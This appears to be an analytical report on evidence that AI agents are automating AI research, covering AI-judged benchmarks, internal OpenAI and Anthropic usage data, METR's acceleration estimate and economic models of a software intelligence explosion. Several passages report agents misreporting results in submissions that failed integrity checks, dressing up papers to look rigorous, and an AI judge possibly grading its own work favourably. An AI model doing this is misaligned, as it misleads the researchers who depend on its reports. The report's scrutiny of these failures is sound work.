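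An AI judge may give the same submission different grades when grading it repeatedly. Lee and colleagues had two models each grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual conditions, but its inconsistencies more often involved a condition that decided the overall grade.

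The team chose GPT-6 Astra as its judge for this reason, so the top-scoring model graded its own papers. It might favour its own methods and writing style. The scientists can't settle this, because they read no papers by GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5. The evidence for improvement from one generation to the next therefore comes from an AI's interpretation of conditions that experts wrote. No study has yet had experts grade papers from a full series of model generations. Having Opus 5.5 grade all 135 submissions as well would at least show whether GPT-6 Astra's lead depends on the judge.

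The integrity verdicts need a separate check, since the scientists weren't asked about them. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes that earlier studies of misreporting relied on experts or a single AI judge and validated those verdicts only for whole submissions, if at all. Comparing the integrity verdicts with human readers' judgments claim by claim would better show how many of the 114 failures are serious.

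### 936 agent studies on alphaXiv

AI judges also produced the headline result of an experiment on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). Between August 19 and November 12, 2026, agents at 35 laboratories published 936 studies there, mostly on language models and AI agents. People chose the broad themes and paid for the computing, while the agents chose the hypotheses, designed the experiments and criticised each other's work in 229 chat rooms.

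Two AI judges then compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent preprints by people, without knowing which was which. The average scores out of 10 come from the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*.

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
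| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The AI judges gave the human and agent papers similar novelty scores, but Times Higher Education reports that in the same study, 89% of the human papers and 20% of the agents' papers contained a genuinely new method, concept or problem. Either the judges' scores understate a large difference, or most of the new ideas in the human papers were minor. The agents' 20% is higher than the rate on metric tasks, where reviewers accepted 3 of 252 solutions as novel, but the two counts use different standards.

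The agents' lead in rigour is also doubtful. An agent can easily make a paper look rigorous by adding seeds and tables and wording claims more carefully. Reviewers can check whether the experiments took place as described only by examining the code and logs. The national-laboratory study did this, and most submissions failed the check. The alphaXiv team found that reviewing the text alone missed errors in the agents' code. Late in the experiment, one laboratory started a journal in which agents reran the code and data of submitted papers, and this caught flaws that reviewers of the text had overlooked.

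The exchange between agents had some benefits. They often publicly withdrew mistaken claims before publication, and they reported negative results as often as positive ones. But without human direction, their work clustered around small open models and slight variations on existing benchmarks. The team expects better models to remove many of the coding errors, but expects that people will still have to supply original questions. A single 12-week experiment can't support the prediction about original questions, because it didn't compare older and newer models.

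### Open problems with answers a computer can check

Computers can check the answers to some open questions in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. When OpenAI announced ten results by an early Astra model in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) explained that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the real problem and judge whether the result matters.

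*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 questions from the large collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who maintains the website that lists Erdős's problems, chose the 68 for interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August 2026. Each question has a formal statement in Lean, which a model has to prove or disprove. According to Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, a model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time.

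In the first round, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) and the other four models solved none. Two solved problems are too few to measure a rate of progress, and the difference between GPT-6 Astra and any one other model could be luck. AI systems had already solved notable open problems by then. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites the unit distance problem, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points in the plane. Such successes don't show how many attempts failed or what they cost, whereas the benchmark gives every model the same problems and budget.

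GPT-6 Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems can't be compared directly with its zero valid papers on the national-laboratory problems. The Erdős problems had resisted mathematicians for years, while the scientists proposed follow-ups that they thought a competent researcher could carry out. Comparing how agents fail is more useful. An agent that checks its own work too leniently can still produce a convincing paper, but Lean will reject an invalid proof. Adding caveats won't make the proof pass, and Lean's output always shows the agent that the problem remains unsolved. The agent also doesn't have to judge what is worth publishing, because Bloom decided that when he selected the problems.

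By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. None of the models that Epoch AI had evaluated could have learned these solutions in training, because their latest published training cutoff was June 2026. Some of the 17 were solved outside the official runs, by people or by AI systems with different budgets, so they shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line as the two that GPT-6 Astra solved. They show that at least a quarter of the problems can be solved, so later models could score well above 3% on the same set.

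## What AI laboratories report about their own research

Benchmarks and expert reviews cover tasks that someone prepared for a test. Inside AI companies, researchers give agents real work every day, and the companies can record what happens. OpenAI published such records in September and November 2026, and Anthropic did so in June and September. Google DeepMind has released one comparable chart, according to Naam. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases".

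### Agent use at OpenAI

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and one person can run many agents at once. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5 in May, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The October figure is per calendar day, whereas the August figure of 3.1 is per working day. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day, or 2.6 times the August figure.

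Spending rose even faster. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the daily cost of the median researcher's agents rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. For the researcher at the 90th percentile, it rose from over $7,000 to $23,000.

OpenAI's August figure measures how long agents ran, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as three days of research output for every human day. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours on a successful one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same objection. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents can't account for all of the increase.

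OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a step towards the automated researcher it wants by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. In the six months before the report, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents completed only 35% of tasks of that length on their own.

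### Which research tasks agents complete

OpenAI classified its agents' work using a system from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. The system covers more than 60 tasks, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. In January, agents mainly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

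Success rates vary widely between these tasks:

| Task | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The last row refers to the software that runs finished models. Agents do best at watching and explaining, and worst at building systems that other people depend on. This fits the results on SWE-bench Science, where repairs often looked correct but failed hidden tests.

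The rise in the overall success rate is also hard to interpret because success rates differ between tasks. Suppose agents do only monitoring and inference code, at the success rates in the table. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to three fifths, the overall rate rises from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring and technical help, which have the highest success rates, are also the two tasks that OpenAI singled out for growth.

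The bias could also go the other way, because researchers hand over harder work as they come to trust agents. OpenAI reports that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks, and it warns that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the improvement. If OpenAI published the success rate for each kind of task in March as well as October, readers could compare the two months with the mix of tasks held constant.

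In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, leaving out those sessions makes the agents look better than they are. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, according to staff, apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. A classifier that misses the same mistakes as the agent would count some of that work as a success.

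### Doubling times from four success rates

Between March and October, agents' unassisted success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't present these figures as a time horizon, but they can be used to estimate roughly how fast the length of tasks agents can complete is growing.

The first step is to convert them to log-odds. One group of tasks is twice as long as the other, so the difference between the groups is how much the log-odds fall when task length doubles.

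| | 2–4 hours | 4–8 hours | Drop per doubling of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | −1.21 | −1.90 | 0.69 |
| October | −0.16 | −0.62 | 0.46 |
| Gain | 1.05 | 1.28 | |

The doubling time is then

$$7\ \text{months} \times \frac{\text{drop per doubling of length}}{\text{gain in log-odds}}$$

The March slope and the gain on the shorter tasks give 7 × 0.69 / 1.05, or 4.6 months. The October slope and the gain on the longer tasks give 2.5 months, and the other two combinations fall in between. This range includes both of METR's doubling times, 89 and 131 days (about 2.9 and 4.3 months).

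These results are arithmetic on OpenAI's reported figures, and they depend on several assumptions:

- Typical tasks in the two groups would take a person about 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), in both months.
- Log-odds fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises, as in METR's method.
- The mix of tasks, the grading and the estimates of human time did not change in a way that affected the success rates.
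- March and October were typical months.

The range is wide because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which changed the slope. The growth in task length therefore depends on the chosen success rate. The next table shows the task length at several success rates, estimated from a straight line through each month's two points.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
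|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5.7 h | 39 h | 2.5 months |
| 23% | 2.8 h | 14 h | 3.1 months |
| 35% | 1.6 h | 5.7 h | 3.8 months |
| 46% | 1 h | 2.8 h | 4.6 months |
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. In October it was about a seventh of the 16 hours METR measured for Mythos Preview. This sevenfold gap is within the 5- to 18-fold difference METR found between outside contractors and staff who knew the code.

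The flattening can't continue for long. If the log-odds of success for both groups kept rising at their current rates, agents would be equally good at both by December 2027, even though the tasks in one group are twice as long. Seven months of data therefore aren't enough to tell which of these doubling times will hold next year.

### Naam and the 15-minute horizon

Naam's criticism is about the last row of the table. In September he read OpenAI's first charts as showing an 80% horizon that stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. With the newer data, he estimates the horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and at nine minutes for Google.

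The calculation from OpenAI's four figures gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which supports his view of the growth rate. But it extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. OpenAI's percentages are also whole numbers, and because of rounding alone, the horizon could be anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 13 to 21 in October.

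Impossible tasks also strongly affect an 80% horizon, which is why Naam adjusts for them. If one task in ten was impossible in both months, the same calculation for the remaining tasks gives horizons of 15 minutes in March and 26 minutes in October, and a doubling time of nine months instead of 19.

The later data fit a slow rise in the 80% horizon but also show rapid progress at lower success rates. Agents now complete many more of the long tasks but still fail a fair number of short ones. Which measure matters depends on how the company uses the agents. A researcher who can check results quickly gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, but unattended work needs the higher success rate.

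The 80% horizons that Naam derives from Epoch's index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Based on METR's ratio, familiarity with the project would explain a factor of 5 to 18. The remaining factor of about 2 to 7 would have to come from messier work, harsher grading or errors in the conversion.

### Code and automation levels at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is conservative in one respect, because lines that neither Claude nor a person wrote, such as automatically generated code, count toward the total but not toward Claude's share. But it gives a long routine file more weight than a short change that makes an experiment work.

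The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026) estimated that an eightfold increase in code would make researchers 2.3 to 2.9 times as productive. For example, if coding used to take half their time, a standard economic formula gives the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Even these estimates assume that the new code is as valuable as the old, which may not be true if agents write longer programs for the same job.

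Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code sessions succeed. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. That is a gain of 2.2 in log-odds, about twice what OpenAI reports over seven months. The two gains can't be compared directly, because Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI groups them by length. A Claude model grades each session and counts it as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. If the user didn't notice a mistake, the session would therefore look successful.

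In September, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which rates its research work on a scale by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work Anthropic rated in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic's own models did the rating from Slack messages and other work records, which show who did what only to the extent that people wrote it down.

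A moderate, steady rise in the average automation level could produce the jump from 1% to 26%. If automation levels follow a bell curve and work counts as AL4 once it passes 4 on a continuous scale, an average of 3.7 with a standard deviation of about half a level reproduces both August figures. With the same spread, the average in February would have been about 2.8 if Claude led 1% of the work then. The average would have risen by less than one level while the share above the threshold grew 26-fold. The same effect could push the index past 50% quickly, even if the average rises no faster than before.

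### Who has the ideas

An agent can lead a task without having decided that it was worth doing, and OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the ideas they considered central to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). Researchers who worked on later training stages and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

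These recollections come from a few interviews, and people may remember their own part better than the agent's. Still, they are consistent with the shadow evaluations, in which agents handled the engineering but gave up on promising ideas too early.

Anthropic tried to measure this kind of judgment directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. For each one, it gave several Claude models the session up to that point and had them propose the next step. Another Claude model, with access to how the session had turned out, judged whether each proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

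Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. Anthropic had chosen moments when the person went wrong, which made the person's next step easier to beat. On 127 other moments, where the person's next step was strong, the models' proposals won only about 20%. Neither set shows how well agents would do in ordinary research, because nobody knows in advance which decisions will turn out badly.

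The gain between the two models is more informative than either score. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 13-point gain is slightly more than twice the standard error, so the newer model is probably better at choosing a next step. But a person had already started the investigation in which the model made these choices, and a model could become very good at choosing next steps and still be poor at choosing what to investigate.

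### What staff think agents are worth

In March, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI at all. The median answer was about four times as much. By October, users of its most capable internal model put the figure at around 12 in informal polls on Slack. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

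Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat less than a factor of four, and METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into answering the polls, and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

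OpenAI asked its staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of its computing power. The median answers among 101 people were 40% of headcount and 30% of computing power. Enthusiastic guesses are less likely when people have to name what they would give up.

These answers imply a much smaller benefit. If a team with agents and 60% of its people produces as much as the full team without agents, then agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 / 0.6). This assumes that output is proportional to headcount, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues even hypothetically. But 1.7 is so far below 12 that the estimate clearly depends as much on how a company asks the question as on the agents.

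### Has AI doubled the pace at Anthropic?

Changes in the models would be better evidence than opinions about productivity. In September, Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress for a sustained period. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August 12 to October 29, and published its findings in November.

METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR's estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier Anthropic estimate of 1.7 left out the newest unreleased models.

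METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. On these central estimates, progress is twice as fast as before, and would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI. AI therefore accounts for a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. So METR's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's September conclusion, which was about acceleration due to AI. At the upper end of METR's range, the same calculation gives a factor of slightly more than two.

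Others read the report differently. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and agrees that progress has sped up, but concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

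The acceleration may also have causes that have little to do with agents. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's faster growth came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other inputs, such as more staff or more computing power for experiments, could have contributed. METR also notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify.

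OpenAI's index suggests a smaller change. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured across the field from late 2024. This 17% difference is hard to interpret because the two indices use different benchmarks. A better test would compare OpenAI's recent progress with its earlier progress on the same index.

Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence that was most useful for the conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others accelerate too.

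The companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate how much agents speed up their research. OpenAI sells the agents it is measuring. Friar repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays two days after the research report, in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), a post about the company's business prospects. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings. But a high estimate can bring a company closer to thresholds in its own safety policy and invite regulation. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish has promised a further report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

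## How partial automation changes the pace of research

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in 2026 as in 2024, but METR estimates that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. One reason for such a gap is that writing code is only part of research, and speeding up one part can save at most the time that part used to take.

### Amdahl's law and its assumptions

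Engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing. If agents do a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

If agents speed up 60 hours of a 100-hour project tenfold, those 60 hours shrink to six and the other 40 stay the same. The project then takes 46 hours, making it 2.2 times as fast. Even if agents did their part instantly, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. Speeding up 80 of the hours tenfold would instead make it 3.6 times as fast. Past a certain point, automating more tasks therefore helps more than speeding up the ones agents already do.

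The formula describes a single project whose steps happen one after another. If the researcher works on another project during the six hours the agents are running, each project takes 40 hours of human time, and the researcher finishes 2.5 times as many. A laboratory can get the same benefit by moving its programmers to the remaining tasks, as long as the programmers are good at those tasks. Each project still takes 46 hours from start to finish.

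The formula also assumes that every project needs the same amount of each kind of work. But if agents make experiments easy to run, a researcher can run 50 of them and spend less time deciding which to run. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0 the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, and the higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other.

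Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives how much research output can grow when AI labour is unlimited but people still have to do a share 1 − *a* of the tasks:

$$\text{maximum increase} = \left(\frac{1}{1-a}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

With 60% of tasks automated, a laboratory can become at most 2.5 times as productive if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0, as in Amdahl's law. The maximum is 3.4 times at σ = 0.25 and 10.5 times at σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. Tadepalli takes that value from an economic model of AI automation because nobody has measured σ for AI research, so the true maximum could be closer to 2.5 or to 10 times.

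### Two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

In AI research, the share of automated work and the speed of the agents don't stay fixed, because better agents help to build still better ones. Tadepalli asks when this feedback would make AI progress keep accelerating with a constant number of researchers and constant computing power, which the paper calls a software intelligence explosion. The model starts from a standard equation for technological progress:

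$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*A* is the level of AI technology, *Ȧ* its rate of improvement and *R* the amount of research output. The constant *δ* only sets the scale. If *λ* is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A larger *β* means ideas get harder to find more quickly.

Better technology raises *R* by increasing both the share of research tasks agents can do (their capability) and how much they get done on those tasks per unit of computing power (their efficiency). Higher efficiency has the same effect as adding more automated researchers. The table shows research output as a multiple of what human researchers would produce alone, calculated from the model at σ = 0.61.

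| Share of tasks agents can do | AI labour equal to 10 times the human staff | AI labour equal to 1,000 times the human staff |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 |

Large gains in research output require both more AI labour and a larger share of tasks that AI can do. When AI can do 60% of research tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour less than doubles output, because people can't keep up with the remaining tasks. When AI labour equals 10 times the human staff, raising the share to 90% helps only moderately, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

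An explosion therefore requires capability and efficiency to improve fast enough at the same time. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio of growth rates that must exceed 1:

$$r_{\text{efficiency}} = \frac{g_{\text{eff}}}{g_R} \qquad r_{\text{capability}} = \frac{k\,q\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency on fixed tasks (*g*<sub>eff</sub>) | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
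| Growth of research staff (*g<sub>R</sub>*) | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth of METR's time horizon (*g<sub>h</sub>*) | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Share of horizon growth due to better software (*q*) | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| How quickly long tasks become rare (*k*) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The growth rates are logarithmic, so 0.86 means that staff grows 2.4-fold a year. The parameter *k* determines how much more work is automated as time horizons lengthen. When *k* is 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

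The baseline values give 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. An efficiency ratio of 1.07 means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two that the next doubling requires. Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and only the capability condition held in 37%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

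### How solid the two ratios are

The capability ratio looks high, but it depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that an agent can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, which isn't true of the agents in METR's tests. The estimate of *k* is based on the lengths of only 15 tasks, all over four hours, that METR chose for a test suite, and these may differ from the work in a laboratory.

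The capability ratio falls to 1.4 if *k* is 0.52, and to about 1.4 if σ is zero. If both are true, the ratio is 0.5, and human work would hold back progress however efficient the agents became.

The efficiency ratio could much more easily be wrong. Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 for the rate of efficiency progress is a weighted average of four estimates, which range from 0.09 to 1.17. The highest is based on how fast the price of running a model with a fixed score on science questions has fallen, and would give a ratio of 1.4. The lowest counts only training improvements that work equally well for small and large models, and would give a ratio of 0.1. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs combined.

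The baseline counts only staff as research effort. If computing power for experiments also counts, research effort has grown faster, at 1.15 instead of 0.86, and the efficiency ratio drops to 0.8. Progress would then slow down without more people or computing power.

### The strength of the feedback today

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition is a product of three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

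$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor is the return to research. *g<sub>A</sub>* is the growth of algorithmic efficiency, or how fast the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return is 1. The last factor, 6.5, is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. It corresponds to a gain of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each doubling of efficiency.

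The middle factor, how much research effort grows with capability, is the hardest to measure, so the team calculates how large it would have to be. With a return of 1, doubling efficiency again takes twice the research effort. One doubling adds 4.5 ECI points, so each point would have to increase research effort by about 15% to supply the effort needed for the next doubling.

The observed figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort by 48% instead of 100%.

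Feedback this weak can still speed up research. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling of efficiency leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large as the original, then one 0.32 times as large, and so on. Including the original doubling, these gains add up to about 2.3 times the original improvement. That is similar to METR's estimate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration at Anthropic, although the factor of 2.3 would take time to build up.

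The 9% is a rough estimate, partly because the fourfold gain is for Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues also think that staff overestimated their gain, and that research effort rises less than people's productivity because research effort also includes computing power. Most of these problems suggest that the feedback is weaker than 9%.

But 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the latest models may raise productivity more per point. If the first eight points raised it by only 10% in total, the last eight must have raised it by 17.5% each to reach a factor of four, which would already be above the threshold. In October, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly 12-fold gain. That would be about enough to meet the threshold if it came from only 16 points, but the internal model they used was newer and probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude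 3.7 Sonnet.

The conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms improve. The paper cites one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the observed 9%. In notes for METR (2026), two of the nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

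The two papers are compatible, because the feedback could be too weak now and become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues test its strength at today's level of automation, while Tadepalli's conditions concern the long run, as the share of work left to people approaches zero. Both results depend heavily on how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, which companies could measure far better than outsiders can.

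Acceleration could also start and then stop. If training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and agents make one of them 100 times as efficient, training still needs about half as much computing power as before. This is Amdahl's law applied to algorithms. Further progress would then depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and expect agents to cause them, because agents help more with some parts of training than with others.

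### Computing power for experiments

Testing a new training method requires training models with it. Agents can propose ten times as many methods, but a laboratory with the same number of chips can't test ten times as many at the same scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model.

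Whether limited computing power holds back progress depends on how large the experiments have to be. Tadepalli reports two estimates by Whitfill and Wu of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. If all research computing is counted, the elasticity is 2.58, so more labour can make up for fewer chips. If only experiments near the size of the largest models are counted, it is −0.10, which is effectively zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra chips.

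There is evidence for both views. In one analysis that Tadepalli cites, training became 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Researchers could easily misjudge such changes from small experiments. But they can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Agents might improve those predictions and so reduce the need for large experiments.

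Training also takes time that extra researchers can't remove. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can last three months or more. Companies can improve an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much improvement that approach can produce.

### Human review and the gap between code and releases

The best evidence on human review comes from ordinary software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

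| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The effect gets smaller at each stage because people still have to review the changes, combine them and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. In their model, if a stage depends equally on code from the previous stage and on human effort, unlimited code would raise the stage's output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

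A release can contain a small fix or a year of work, so the amount of finished software may have grown by more than 30%. But Demirer and colleagues also found that although more new apps had appeared in four app marketplaces since mid-2025, total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. Some of the extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and faster code review would not solve either problem.

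If the same elasticity applied to AI research, Tadepalli's capability ratio would fall from 3.45 to 1.8, still above 1. The comparison is loose because Demirer and colleagues measured stages of software production, while Tadepalli's σ concerns different research tasks.

Review could limit research even more than software development, because a wrong result can go unnoticed for years, while users soon notice when an app crashes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models work as a series of decisions, some of which are new to the agent and need human judgment. If the share that needs human judgment stays the same, a task ten times as long needs ten times as much human effort. Better agents therefore let people take on much larger projects only if they reduce that share.

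### Choosing what to work on

Researchers also spend much of their time on ideas that fail. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, who spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that each 1% of speed-up took about 16 hours of human work.

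Agents can get through failed experiments much faster than people can, but this helps less if they choose worse experiments. If one in ten of a researcher's ideas works and one in a hundred of an agent's, the agent has to test ideas ten times as fast to keep up. It also uses ten times as many experiments for each success, which is a problem when computing power is scarce. METR had six models continue from an already highly optimised version of the speedrun, with up to $10,000 each. So far, agents have made only small contributions.

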